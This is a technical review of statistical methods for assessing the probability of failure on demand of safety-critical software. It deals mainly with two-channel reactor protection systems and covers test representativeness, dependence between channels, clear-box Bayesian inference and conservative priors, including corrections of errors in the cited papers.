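All these results assume that the tests resemble real use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much worse the bound gets when they don't. They group demands into classes, such as loss of coolant or pump failure, and divide each class's share of real demands by its share of the tests. The largest of these ratios closely approximates, and slightly overstates, the factor by which the bound gets worse.

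In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, which supports a bound of 10⁻³ on the probability of failure per demand at 95% confidence. One class received only six tests because the planners expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. Suppose it actually makes up 10.2%. Six successes are compatible with a failure rate of 39% on that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 0.04, so the change in the mix of demands alone makes the bound forty times worse.

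The remedy takes fairly little extra testing if the planners allow for it in advance. Another 300 tests on the neglected class bring the bound back to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests to every class makes the original campaign 50% larger and keeps the bound at 10⁻³ for any error of up to ten percentage points in a class's share. If the planners are worried only about very rare events, running at least five tests for each of 50 rare classes adds at most 250 tests to a campaign of 4,600.

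Test results can be perfect even if the profile is wrong. The error would show in the plant's records if some kinds of demand occurred more often than the test plan allowed for. Protection systems receive so few real demands that the error could take years to show, so the assessor also has to examine how the planners estimated the frequencies.

### When the tests are not independent

Ten thousand tests provide much weaker evidence if they are all variations on a few situations. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider an assessor who mostly believes the tests are independent but isn't sure. Besides the pfd, their model has one other unknown, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If this probability is higher than the pfd, failures and successes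 both come in clusters.

In one example, the assessor assigns a 5% probability to test outcomes clustering and another 5% to their tending to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulate, worst-case confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. The possibility of alternating outcomes makes no noticeable difference. The fall comes from the most extreme clustering, in which every test repeats the result of the first. A system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999. If the tests were independent, even a system with a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would have less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000. A very long run of successes is therefore evidence that the tests were uninformative.

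This is a worst case, and few assessors would assign their whole 5% to the possibility that every test repeats the first. But it shows that more tests of the same kind cannot settle a doubt about the tests themselves. Salako and Zhao suggest that such a run might occur because the demands are unrepresentatively easy or because the checking procedure misses failures. In a reactor protection system, the reset after each trip is a reason to think the tests are independent, but it does not prevent the demands from being too easy. Testers could look for clustering by measuring how similar successive demands are and how much of the code each one exercises.

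In their other paper, Salako and Zhao show that confidence no longer collapses if the software may be free of faults, since a perfect system would also produce an endless run of successes. With a 70% prior probability of perfection and a 5% doubt about clustering, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%. They also find cases where a few isolated failures eventually leave the assessor more confident than if there had been none, because a failure followed by successes proves that the tests do not all repeat one another.

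### When the verdict or the software is wrong

A person or program, called the *oracle*, has to decide whether each response was correct. This is fairly easy for a protection system, because every simulated accident should end in a trip. If an oracle misses half of all failures at random, 10,000 passes provide only as much evidence as 5,000 passes judged by a perfect oracle. If it consistently misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Testers can check the oracle by running versions with known faults to see whether it catches them, or by rechecking a sample of the passes with another method.

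The results also apply only to the exact software that was tested. In the nuclear practice that Bishop and Povyakalo describe, if a failure occurs, the software is corrected and testing starts again from scratch. Comparing the tested and installed versions reveals any later change, provided the comparison includes configuration data as well as code. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, likewise limit their results to the periods between significant updates. They point to methods for carrying evidence across a change, but these need additional support, such as an argument that the change was an improvement or prior confidence that the software is free of faults.

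Their own paper examines verdicts that are correct but leave out detail. A safety monitor in a self-driving car can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. As long as it never fails, a log that does not distinguish the two supports the same claim as one that does. After a single failure, the assessor with the cruder log may think a modest number of further successes will restore the lost confidence. In one of their scenarios, an assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about a thousand times as many, and with weaker prior beliefs no number is enough. Both calculations use the worst prior, but the one based on the cruder log is too optimistic. Black-box tests of a two-channel system also leave out detail, because they count a demand as a success even if one channel failed on it.

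## Using the recorded outcome of each channel

Suppose a two-channel system handles 10,000 test demands without failing, but channel A fails on ten of them and channel B on five others. Black-box inference does not use these fifteen channel failures, although they are evidence of how much the two channels' failure regions overlap.

*Clear-box inference* uses the recorded outcome of each channel on every demand. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, explained how to do this for a 1-out-of-2 system, and Littlewood and colleagues published a fuller version in 2002. Each demand has four possible outcomes. Writing *q* for the joint pfd:

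| Channel A | Channel B | Times seen in *N* demands | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | r₁ | *q* |
| fails | acts | r₂ | pA − *q* |
| acts | fails | r₃ | pB − *q* |
| acts | acts | r₄ | 1 − pA − pB + *q* |

The probability of seeing a given set of counts follows the multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. Apart from a constant, the likelihood is:

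*q*^r₁ · (pA − *q*)^r₂ · (pB − *q*)^r₃ · (1 − pA − pB + *q*)^r₄

The assessor uses the recorded outcome of each channel to update a joint prior over pA, pB and *q*, then averages over pA and pB to get a posterior for *q* alone. A computer can do the arithmetic. Choosing the prior is harder, because the assessor has to specify how the three unknowns depend on each other. For example, the assessor has to decide how much their opinion of B, or of the overlap, should change if A turns out worse than expected.

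Littlewood and colleagues chose Bayesian inference partly because the usual classical calculations don't combine evidence about the channels with evidence about the system. If channel A passes 100 tests alone and the system then passes 50, those calculations give less confidence in the system than in A, even though the system cannot be less reliable than A.

### A convenient prior that makes the records worthless

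Statisticians often pick a prior from a family that keeps its form when data arrive, since this reduces updating to addition. For four outcomes, that family is the *Dirichlet distribution*. It gives each outcome a positive weight, which acts like a number of imaginary earlier observations, and the assessor updates it by adding each count to its weight. If a₁ is the weight for joint failure and *a* is the sum of all four weights, the posterior mean of the joint pfd is:

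(a₁ + r₁) / (*a* + *N*)

The posterior for *q* is a beta distribution with parameters a₁ + r₁ and *a* − a₁ + *N* − r₁, so it does not depend on r₂ and r₃, the counts of single-channel failures. Black-box inference gives the same distribution if it starts from the same beliefs about *q*. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that an assessor with a Dirichlet prior gains nothing from the channel records, whatever they contain.

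An extreme case shows how odd this is. If all four weights are 1 and the pair gets through 10,000 demands without a joint failure, the posterior mean is 1/10,004. It is the same whether both channels had perfect records or A failed on 5,000 of the demands and B on the other 5,000, even though the second record would be overwhelming evidence that the channels fail on different demands.

The reason is that the Dirichlet distribution assumes *q* is unrelated to how the remaining probability divides among the other three outcomes. Few assessors would accept this if asked directly, because most would expect fewer joint failures from a pair whose channels rarely fail on their own.

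### When the channel pfds are known

Some channels have such a long service history that an assessor might treat their pfds as known. Littlewood and colleagues take pA = 0.001 and pB = 0.0005, which leaves only the joint pfd uncertain. It must lie between 0 and 0.0005, and in their main example the assessor considers all values in that range equally likely. The prior mean is 0.00025, so the assessor expects about half of B's failures to coincide with failures of A.

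The pair then handles 10,000 demands. A fails ten times and B five times, exactly the numbers expected from their pfds. The assessor's belief should depend on how many of those failures coincided.

| Joint failures | Median, black-box | Median, clear-box | 95th percentile, black-box | 95th percentile, clear-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.86 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.96 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.71 × 10⁻⁴ |
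| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.83 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.13 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 3.75 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ |

With no joint failures, the channel records lower the 95th percentile by 37%. If all five of B's failures coincide with failures of A, the records make the assessor more pessimistic, which shows that black-box inference was too optimistic. The benefit also depends on the prior. With a prior concentrated around 0.00025 and no joint failures, the records lower the 95th percentile only from 3.06 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.69 × 10⁻⁴.

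Both versions of the paper are wrong about the case with no joint failures. The expected number of joint failures if the channels fail independently is 10 × 5 / 10,000, or 0.005, but both versions give it as 2.5 and conclude that seeing none suggests negative correlation. The figure of 2.5 is the expected number under the prior (10,000 × 0.00025). Seeing none is therefore evidence against the heavy overlap that the assessor initially expected, and independent channels would almost always produce this result. The posterior median of 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ is still a hundred times the product of the two pfds.

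A later example in the same papers contains a similar error. Channel A fails 24 times and channel B 20 times in 4,000 demands, and the papers give the expected number of joint failures under independence as 1.4. The correct value is 24 × 20 / 4,000 = 0.12. The one joint failure in the example is therefore weak evidence of positive correlation, not of negative correlation as the papers state.

### How much the records can prove

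The joint pfd equals pB multiplied by the probability that A fails when B has failed. Each demand on which B fails is in effect a test of A. If A handles all five such demands, the black-box formula for five tests gives 95% confidence that the probability of A failing when B does is at most 45%. Multiplying by the known pB gives a joint pfd of at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. This bound doesn't depend on any prior for the overlap and is slightly lower than the 3 × 10⁻⁴ from 10,000 successes of the pair.

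This small advantage disappears at lower targets. To show that the pair does no worse than independent channels would, the assessor needs to show that A fails on at most one in a thousand of the demands on which B fails. That takes about 3,000 failures of B, all handled by A. At a pfd of 0.0005, B needs six million demands to fail 3,000 times. Black-box inference would need the same number of failure-free tests of the pair to support a joint pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The channel records help to rule out a joint pfd close to those of the channels, but they do not reduce the testing needed to support a very low one.

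### How a perfect record can lower confidence

Now suppose that neither channel fails in the 10,000 demands, which is the best possible test result. With the channel pfds still fixed at 0.001 and 0.0005, the assessor becomes less confident in the system, because the median for the joint pfd rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to more than 4 × 10⁻⁴.

This follows from the likelihood. With no failures of any kind, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are all zero and only the last factor is left:

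(1 − pA − pB + *q*)^*N*

Since pA and pB are fixed, the probability that neither channel fails on a demand increases with *q*. At least one channel fails on 0.15% of demands if the failure regions are disjoint, but on only 0.1% if B's region lies wholly inside A's. A run without any failure is therefore more likely when the regions overlap. Over 10,000 demands, its probability is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for *q* = 0 and 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for *q* = 0.0005, about 150 times higher. Littlewood and colleagues note that the posterior is worse than the prior for any number of demands.

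Even the higher of those probabilities is only about 1 in 22,000. A real assessor seeing such a run would start to doubt the channel pfds, but the model does not allow this. A small doubt would remove the paradox. Suppose that, before the run, the assessor had given a 1% probability to both channels having a pfd of 10⁻⁵. Such a pair has at least an 82% chance of completing 10,000 demands without any failure. After the run, the assessor would be 99.9% sure of having the better pair, whose joint pfd cannot exceed 10⁻⁵.

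Admitting some uncertainty about the channels is not always enough, though. In another example, the channel pfds have bell-shaped priors that lead the assessor to expect about 27 failures of A and 20 of B in 4,000 demands. When neither channel fails, the median for the joint pfd still rises, from about 0.0023 to 0.0035. The priors give so little probability to very low channel pfds that overlap between the channels' failures remains the more plausible explanation for seeing none. A prior for clear-box inference must give enough probability to both channels being much better than the assessor expects.

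### A simplified prior from upper bounds

Because a full joint prior is hard to specify, Littlewood and colleagues looked for a safe substitute. In their method, the assessor states an upper bound on each channel's pfd and a prior for the joint pfd. The calculation then treats each channel's pfd as if it were known to equal its bound.

In the cases they tried where the test results were broadly in line with the prior, the simplified prior gave more pessimistic results than the full prior. With 20 failures of A, 15 of B and no joint failures in 4,000 demands, the 95th percentile was 0.0033, compared with 0.0007 under the full prior. These percentiles are rough. For 4,000 demands with no joint failures, the same table gives a black-box 95th percentile of 0.0005, but it should be about 0.00075. Errors of this size don't explain the gap between the results from the two priors.

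There is a good reason to expect pessimism. The slope of the log-likelihood as *q* increases is:

r₁/*q* − r₂/(pA − *q*) − r₃/(pB − *q*) + r₄/(1 − pA − pB + *q*)

Raising pA or pB never lowers this slope at any value of *q*, so it moves the posterior towards higher joint pfds. If the channel pfds were known, overstating them would therefore always be safe, provided the prior for *q* stayed the same.

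This argument fails when the channel pfds are uncertain. Littlewood and colleagues warned that the substitute might not be conservative when the results were virtually impossible under the prior, and they had no general conditions under which it is safe. It can also fail to be conservative on quite ordinary results. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that both channels have a pfd of 0.001 and never fail together, but gives a 10% probability to both having a pfd of 0.01 and a joint pfd of 0.001. In 1,000 demands, each channel fails ten times, never together. Under the full prior, so many failures make it practically certain that this is the worse pair, and the mean joint pfd is 0.001. The simplified prior fixes both channel pfds at 0.01, so the assessor learns nothing from the number of failures. Its mean joint pfd is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly thirty times too low.

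The substitute is also of little use when neither channel fails, the desired result for a protection system, because fixing the channel pfds brings back the paradox.

### Upgrading a system with off-the-shelf channels

Old plants often have to replace equipment that nobody makes any more. In *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems Upgraded with Fault-Tolerant Off-the-Shelf Software*, Popov (2012) considers an existing system in which two bought-in channels replace one part. The upgraded system has four components: the two channels, their interface and the rest of the system. Each can succeed or fail on a demand, so there are 16 possible outcomes, which require a prior over 15 unknowns.

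Popov assumes a perfect interface and splits the problem into two models with only three unknowns each. The coarse model treats the new pair as a single unit alongside the rest of the system, and the refined model uses only the records of the two channels. To combine them, Popov replaces the coarse model's distribution for the pair's pfd with the refined model's posterior. He does not change the coarse model's posterior for the rest of the system conditional on that pfd.

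To find out whether this improves predictions, he simulated four systems and split their demands into batches. Before each batch, every model assigned a probability to each possible number of system failures. A model's score was the product of the probabilities it had assigned to the numbers that occurred. The combined model was often the most accurate, but not always. In a run of 40,000 demands, its score reached 7,000 times that of the coarse model, but plain black-box inference eventually scored higher. In another case the three models were indistinguishable.

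Popov concludes that nobody can know beforehand whether black-box inference will be too optimistic or too pessimistic for a given system, since this depends on both the prior and the data. He proposes running several models and repeatedly checking which predicts best. The simulated systems failed at least once in about a thousand demands, so there were failures to predict. For a system that never fails under test, each model mostly predicts no failures, correctly, so the scores do little to distinguish the models.

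Popov allows a channel's record in other plants to support the prior, though the channel's pfd may be different there. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues address a related problem in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, where they use the failure history of an old system in a conservative Bayesian assessment of its replacement.

### Testing a hypothesis about simultaneous failure

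Kristiansen (2011), in *A component-based approach for assessing reliability of compound software*, compares two hypotheses, that the joint pfd is at or below an acceptable value and that it is above that value. The assessor gives each a prior probability and tests until the probability of the first reaches a required level, say 99%.

The method began with single programs, and Kristiansen found that priors that seemed harmless could be far from cautious. In earlier work by other researchers, an assessor was only 1% sure that a program's pfd was below 10⁻⁴ and spread the other 99% evenly between 10⁻⁴ and 1. The assessor then needed 6,831 failure-free tests for 99% confidence, compared with 46,050 in the classical calculation. Fewer tests were enough because the prior put almost all of that 99% on programs so bad that a few tests would rule them out, and hardly any on programs slightly worse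 than 10⁻⁴, which are harder to detect.

Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone, in *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*, apply the method to a phone service that helps people with dementia find their way home. One component gets the phone's position from GPS and has a failure probability of 0.01. If it fails, a second component, with a failure probability of 0.001, uses mobile networks and Wi-Fi. The method treats these figures as known and assumes that the failures are not negatively correlated, so the probability that both components fail is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The aim is to show that it is at most 9.9 × 10⁻⁵.

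A classical calculation requires 46,557 failure-free tests. Spreading the prior evenly over the permitted range raises this to 51,793, although the assessor now has more information. The range excludes every value below 10⁻⁵, and a long run of successes would otherwise support those values most strongly, so the assessor needs a longer run to reach the same confidence.

Kristiansen and colleagues also report that a more informative prior, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 66 fitted to the same range, cuts the number of tests to 951. But this prior gives a 99.8% probability of meeting the target before any test, so by their formula the assessor would not need to test at all. They do point out that the number of tests is highly sensitive to the choice of prior.

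This method uses the channel pfds to limit the range but then counts only joint failures, so it is black-box inference once testing begins. If both components ran on all 46,557 demands, the GPS component would fail about 470 times and the other about 47 times. Apart from counting joint failures, the method ignores which demands each component failed on.

Kristiansen also studied programs submitted to an online programming contest, looking for evidence on which to base the prior. Small differences in measures such as program length did not help predict whether two programs would fail together, but mature programs that differed greatly on such measures hardly ever failed together.

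### Later work on priors, and a way to avoid them

Flat priors remain a problem. Salako and Muhammad compare a uniform prior on a single pfd with the worst prior that gives the same probabilities to three broad ranges. To claim a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands with the uniform prior and 46,861 with the worst prior. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

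After a failure, an assessor who has stated probabilities for only two ranges cannot make any reliability claim, because the worst prior then allows a pfd arbitrarily close to 1. This matters for clear-box inference, which is most informative when the channels fail. In the published examples, conservative priors for several unknowns also put all their probability on a few points, but explicit formulas are harder to obtain.

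Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use no prior. They assess chains of AI agents, which fail if any agent fails, using logs of every agent's performance on the same tasks. They calculate confidence intervals for how often the agents succeed individually and in combination, then find the lowest system reliability under any pattern of dependence that fits those intervals. For a chain of four agents, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.25 to 0.41.

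They also prove that fitting a standard model of dependence can be worse than using no model. If the model has the wrong form, more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value until the interval excludes the true value.

For a 1-out-of-2 system, their approach would gain almost nothing from the channel records. The count of joint failures already limits the joint pfd, and without a prior or well-established channel pfds, failures of only one channel can't tighten that limit. Most of what clear-box inference adds therefore comes from the assessor's beliefs about how the three pfds relate.

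### What to log in service

The log needs an entry for every demand, including those that both channels handled, with the outcome of each channel. Separate failure totals for A and B would not show how often both channels failed on the same demand. With only those totals, an assessor following *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, could bound the joint failure rate but not estimate it, unless someone had demonstrated that the channels fail independently.

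Recording both channels' outcomes can take some engineering. If channel A trips the reactor quickly, the accident may end before channel B has had to respond, so a missing response from B cannot be counted as a success or a failure. The phone service has a more severe version of this problem because its backup runs only after the GPS component has failed. Operators can tell from its log how often the backup fails on those occasions, but not how often it would fail on the rest. They can fill such gaps by saving the sensor readings from each demand and replaying them through the channel that did not get to act.

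Each entry should also identify the software version and configuration, the kind of demand, and whether a failure came from a hardware breakdown or a design fault. Without the version, an assessor could pool failures from before and after a repair. Recording the kind of demand lets the assessor check whether the two channels tend to fail in the same kinds of accident.

A single reactor meets so few real demands that most of its recorded outcomes will come from tests and replays. A product sold in large numbers, such as a database server, builds up records much faster. Popov suggests starting with the black-box model and moving to the more detailed one as channel data arrive. This is possible only if the operator has recorded each channel's outcome separately from the start.

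## Checking the argument that cautious channel figures make up for dependence

Before a system enters service, an assessor often has only a figure for each channel, some tests of the pair and an opinion about how different the two designs are. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe a licensing case of this kind, which they learned about from engineers who worked on it. A two-channel protection system with software in both channels needed a joint pfd of 10⁻⁶. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other, and multiplied the two figures. They accepted that the channels might not fail independently, but thought any dependence would probably be modest because they expected an extensive review of how the designs differed. They also believed both channel figures were so pessimistic that they would cover any remaining dependence.

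Such an argument can turn out to be right. Suppose each channel is ten times better than claimed, so that A has a true pfd of 10⁻⁵ and B a true pfd of 10⁻³. The joint pfd is then at most 10⁻⁶ as long as B handles at least nine out of ten of the demands on which A fails. This is a much weaker requirement than independence, under which B would handle 999 out of 1,000. But if B fails whenever A does, the joint pfd is 10⁻⁵, ten times too high. Cautious channel figures guarantee the claim without any assumption about dependence only if one channel has a true pfd of 10⁻⁶ or lower, and the system then does not need the other channel to meet the claim.

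Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the argument offsets dependence between the channels with caution in the channel figures, although the two are very different. An assessor learns that a channel is better than its figure by testing and analysing that channel, but this does not show whether its remaining failures coincide with the other channel's. The engineers had not quantified the caution or the dependence, so nobody could check that the first outweighed the second. They also had not said how confident they were in the final figure of 10⁻⁶.

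Bishop and colleagues recall that at Sizewell B, too, nobody could say clearly how confident the assessor was in the accepted figure of 10⁻³, or how confident the regulator needed to be. British safety practice requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Someone in the study group that Littlewood chaired afterwards suggested adding a matching rule that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but by 2011 nobody had taken it up.

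### Putting a number on the doubt

Littlewood and Povyakalo keep the spirit of the engineers' argument but make its assumptions explicit. The assessor's *doubt*, *d*, is the probability that the pair does not meet the condition they call not worse than independence:

*d* = P(joint pfd > pA·pB)

The calculation takes the two channel pfds as known. The assessor therefore has two beliefs about the joint pfd. It is at most pA·pB with probability 1 − *d*, and it is certainly no greater than the smaller channel pfd. As for a single system, the worst prior puts all the probability as high as these beliefs allow, with 1 − *d* at pA·pB and *d* at the smaller channel pfd. The chance that the system fails on the next demand is therefore at most:

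pA·pB·(1 − *d*) + min(pA, pB)·*d*

For the licensing case, with channel figures of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² and a doubt of 10%, this comes to 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the target. Cutting the doubt to 1% still gives 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the target.

With these channel figures, any doubt puts the bound above 10⁻⁶, because the bound is an average of two possibilities and 10⁻⁶ is the better one. Testing can't bring the bound down to 10⁻⁶, since it only moves probability from the worse possibility towards the better one. An assessor who wants to claim 10⁻⁶ therefore has to include the supposed pessimism in the calculation, by stating lower channel pfds and defending them. Littlewood and Povyakalo use pairs of channel pfds whose product is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸ in their examples.

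### What failure-free tests of the pair add

Suppose the pair then handles *N* representative demands without a system failure. The worst-case mean has the same form as for a single system, with pA·pB as the lower point. The upper point, *z*, is again the value that makes the result largest, but it can no longer exceed the smaller channel pfd:

[(1 − *d*)(1 − pA·pB)^*N* · pA·pB + *d*(1 − *z*)^*N* · *z*] / [(1 − *d*)(1 − pA·pB)^*N* + *d*(1 − *z*)^*N*]

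In the paper's main example, both channels have a pfd of 10⁻³, the doubt is 10% and the pair passes 2,000 tests. Before the tests, the bound is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁴. Afterwards the worst *z* is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. A system that bad has a 35% chance of passing all the tests, compared with 99.8% for one at 10⁻⁶, so the doubt falls from 10% to about 3.8%. The bound falls to 2.06 × 10⁻⁵. (The paper gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ for *z* and 3.65% for the doubt, probably from a coarser search, but the bound is the same to three figures.)

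About 95% of that final bound comes from the remaining doubt. Making the channels look better on paper would hardly change it.

This figure is a mean, so it cannot be compared with the 99% black-box bound that the paper sets beside it. Littlewood and Povyakalo do warn that their worst case is conservative only for the mean. In the worst case for a 99% bound, the doubtful 10% of the probability is left at 10⁻³, and 1.5% is still there after 2,000 successful tests. The same beliefs and tests therefore support a 99% bound of only 10⁻³, which the assessor could claim for one channel alone. Getting below that would take about 2,400 tests.

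### The largest doubt that still supports a claim

An assessor can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the required joint pfd, *P*, and asking how much doubt it can tolerate. The worst-case mean equals *P* when the two points balance around it, like weights on a seesaw:

(1 − *d*)(1 − pA·pB)^*N* · (*P* − pA·pB) = *d*(1 − *z*)^*N* · (*z* − *P*)

Solving for *d* gives the largest permissible doubt:

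*d*max = 1 / [1 + ((*z* − *P*)/(*P* − pA·pB)) · ((1 − *z*)/(1 − pA·pB))^*N*]

In this version, *z* can be written explicitly as the smallest of three values: the two channel pfds and 1 − (1 − *P*)·*N*/(*N* + 1), which is very close to *P* + 1/(*N* + 1).

The table gives the largest permissible doubt for a claim of 10⁻⁶. The top row comes from the formula with *N* = 0 and the others from the paper.

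| Failure-free tests of the pair | Equal channels, product 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | Equal channels, product 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 9.9% | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| 50,000 | 11.3% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 15.3% |
| 100,000 | 21.1% | 21.2% | 22.9% | 23.0% |

The paper's summary of these results lists only the most unequal pairs of channels. A reader who relied on it would think the limit at 10,000 tests is about 10%, but it is about 2.5% for equal channels.

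For equal channels, the number of tests matters far more than extra caution in the channel figures. Suppose the product of the channel figures is 10⁻⁷. If the 5,000 tests run on the software of Sizewell B's primary system had been tests of a complete pair, they would have allowed a doubt of only 1.2%. The 50,000 tests that the regulator expected for the UK EPR would allow 11.3%. The allowable doubt is roughly proportional to the number of tests.

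Caution in the channel figures makes up for some doubt about dependence, but going beyond a factor of about ten adds little. After 100,000 tests, the permissible doubt is zero if the product of the channel pfds equals the target of 10⁻⁶, 12.5% if it is half the target, 21.1% if it is a tenth and 22.9% if it is a hundredth. Even if the product were zero, the limit would be only 23.1%, as long as the calculation assumed neither channel to be better than about 10⁻⁵. The engineers were therefore partly right, since without some caution in the channel figures the claim fails however long the testing.

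### Why unequal channels help

The two unequal pairs in the table do much better than equal ones when there has been little testing. If the better channel has a pfd of 10⁻⁵, complete overlap gives a system pfd ten times the 10⁻⁶ target. If two equal channels have pfds whose product is 10⁻⁷, each pfd is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and complete overlap gives a system pfd about three hundred times the target.

The number of tests needed for a given doubt shows the same effect. With channels at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, an assessor with a 10% doubt needs 43,667 failure-free tests to claim 10⁻⁶. With channels at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², which have the same product, 10,642 are enough. If the doubt is 5%, the first pair needs about 21,100 tests and the second needs none.

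Enough testing removes the advantage. Once the tests alone have pushed the worst *z* below the better channel's pfd, that pfd no longer affects the result, and only the product matters. This happens when *N* exceeds (1 − min(pA, pB)) / (min(pA, pB) − *P*). For a target of 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 10,100 tests if the better channel's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and about 111,000 if it is 10⁻⁵, so the columns of the table nearly agree at 100,000 tests.

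Littlewood and Povyakalo are wary of relying on inequality, because it requires one channel that almost meets the system target unaided. The usual purpose of a second channel is to build a very reliable system from parts that are only modestly reliable. Channel A would also have to pass about 460,000 tests to show a pfd of 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence, which is several times the number of tests saved on the pair.

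They prefer a case with 10⁻⁴ for each channel, 100,000 tests of the pair and a doubt of up to 23%. They think, "somewhat tentatively", that these numbers are plausible for a real safety case. Feasible testing can support claims of 10⁻⁴, and they note that black-box testing would require more than ten times as many tests for 10⁻⁶. But they are again comparing a mean with a 99% bound, which takes 4.6 million tests. A black-box assessor with a uniform prior would need about a million successes for a mean of 10⁻⁶, so when means are compared, their case needs about a tenth as many tests.

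### When the channel pfds are uncertain

No assessor knows pA and pB exactly. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest calculating a conservative mean pfd for each channel, using the single-system method of Bishop and colleagues, and treating these means as the true values. This can be unsafe if the assessor's uncertainties about the two channels are linked. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) starts from the premise that such beliefs will not be independent. Its example concerns one channel's pfd and the other's chance of being imperfect. Seeing channel A fail suggests that the problem was hard for both development teams, so it should also lower the assessor's confidence in B. The same reasoning applies to two ordinary pfds.

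Shared doubt about the two channels can make the mean of the product of their pfds much higher than the product of their means. Suppose an assessor thinks each channel has a 99% chance of a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and a 1% chance of 10⁻². The mean for each is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the product of the means is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. If the doubts about the two channels are unrelated, this is also the mean of the product. If the 1% instead reflects a worry about the shared requirements, so that either both channels are good or both are bad, the mean of the product is 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁶, which is 25 times higher. This happens even if the channels fail independently for any given pair of pfds.

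A safer approach is to use an upper bound for each channel and add the doubts together. If both bounds hold and the pair is no worse than independent, the joint pfd is at most the product of the bounds. The probability that the joint pfd exceeds this product is therefore at most the doubt about dependence plus the doubts about the two bounds, however these doubts are related. In the case that Littlewood and Povyakalo favour, the three doubts must total no more than 22.9%. An assessor who is 99% sure that each channel's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ has 1% doubt about each bound, which leaves 20.9% for dependence.

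This works because the ceiling set by the better channel no longer matters after 100,000 tests. It doesn't work for an assessor who relies on unequal channels to reduce the amount of testing needed. That assessor's calculation treats it as certain that the joint pfd is no higher than the better channel's pfd, and a 1% chance that this ceiling is wrong can't simply be added to the other doubts.

### Channel failures during the tests

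The method is a form of black-box inference, so the tests cannot correct the assumed channel pfds. Suppose that in the example with 2,000 tests, channel A fails on 20 demands and channel B handles all 20. A's pfd now looks more like 10⁻² than the assumed 10⁻³, but the bound stays at 2.06 × 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Povyakalo reply that the second channel's outcome is sometimes unknown because the first has already shut the plant down. They say the method should take both outcomes into account when they are available, but leave this for later work.

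Adding the channel records to the existing calculation does not solve the problem. If neither channel fails in the 2,000 tests, and the calculation still fixes both pfds at 10⁻³, the worst-case doubt rises from 10% to 45% and the mean rises to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and colleagues had already found this paradox, in which a perfect record counts as evidence of overlap. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, cites their result as a warning that restricting an assessor's uncertainty for the sake of caution can have strange side effects. An assessor using the black-box version should at least compare the channels' failure counts with the assumed pfds, and start again if the two are inconsistent.

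Popov also doubts that black-box methods make the assessor's job much simpler. He criticises a group of conservative methods in which the assessor directly states a few probabilities for the system's pfd. He sees no rational way to arrive at these probabilities without first assessing the channels and assuming something about how their failures are related, so the expert still has to do the difficult step, but mentally. This criticism applies only partly to Littlewood and Povyakalo, since their prior depends explicitly on the two channel pfds and leaves only the doubt to the expert's mental judgement.

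### Where the doubt could come from

In private discussions, safety engineers and regulators were willing to give Littlewood and Povyakalo numbers, such as 90% confidence that two channels would fail independently. They usually based these on detailed knowledge of the system's architecture and how it was built. It is unclear whether the same people could defend a probability for "not worse than independent", or whether two of them would reach similar values from the same evidence. Differences between their values would matter, because a doubt of 10% instead of 5% doubles the number of tests for the pair at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Experiments with real programs supply a few values, but those programs are very unlike a protection system.

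According to Salako and Muhammad, turning evidence into stated probabilities remains an open problem for conservative Bayesian methods in general. They suggest that assessors might give a range for each probability instead of a single value. A range would be easy to handle for the doubt about dependence, because the bound always gets worse as the doubt increases. The assessor could say "between 5% and 15%" and calculate with 15%.

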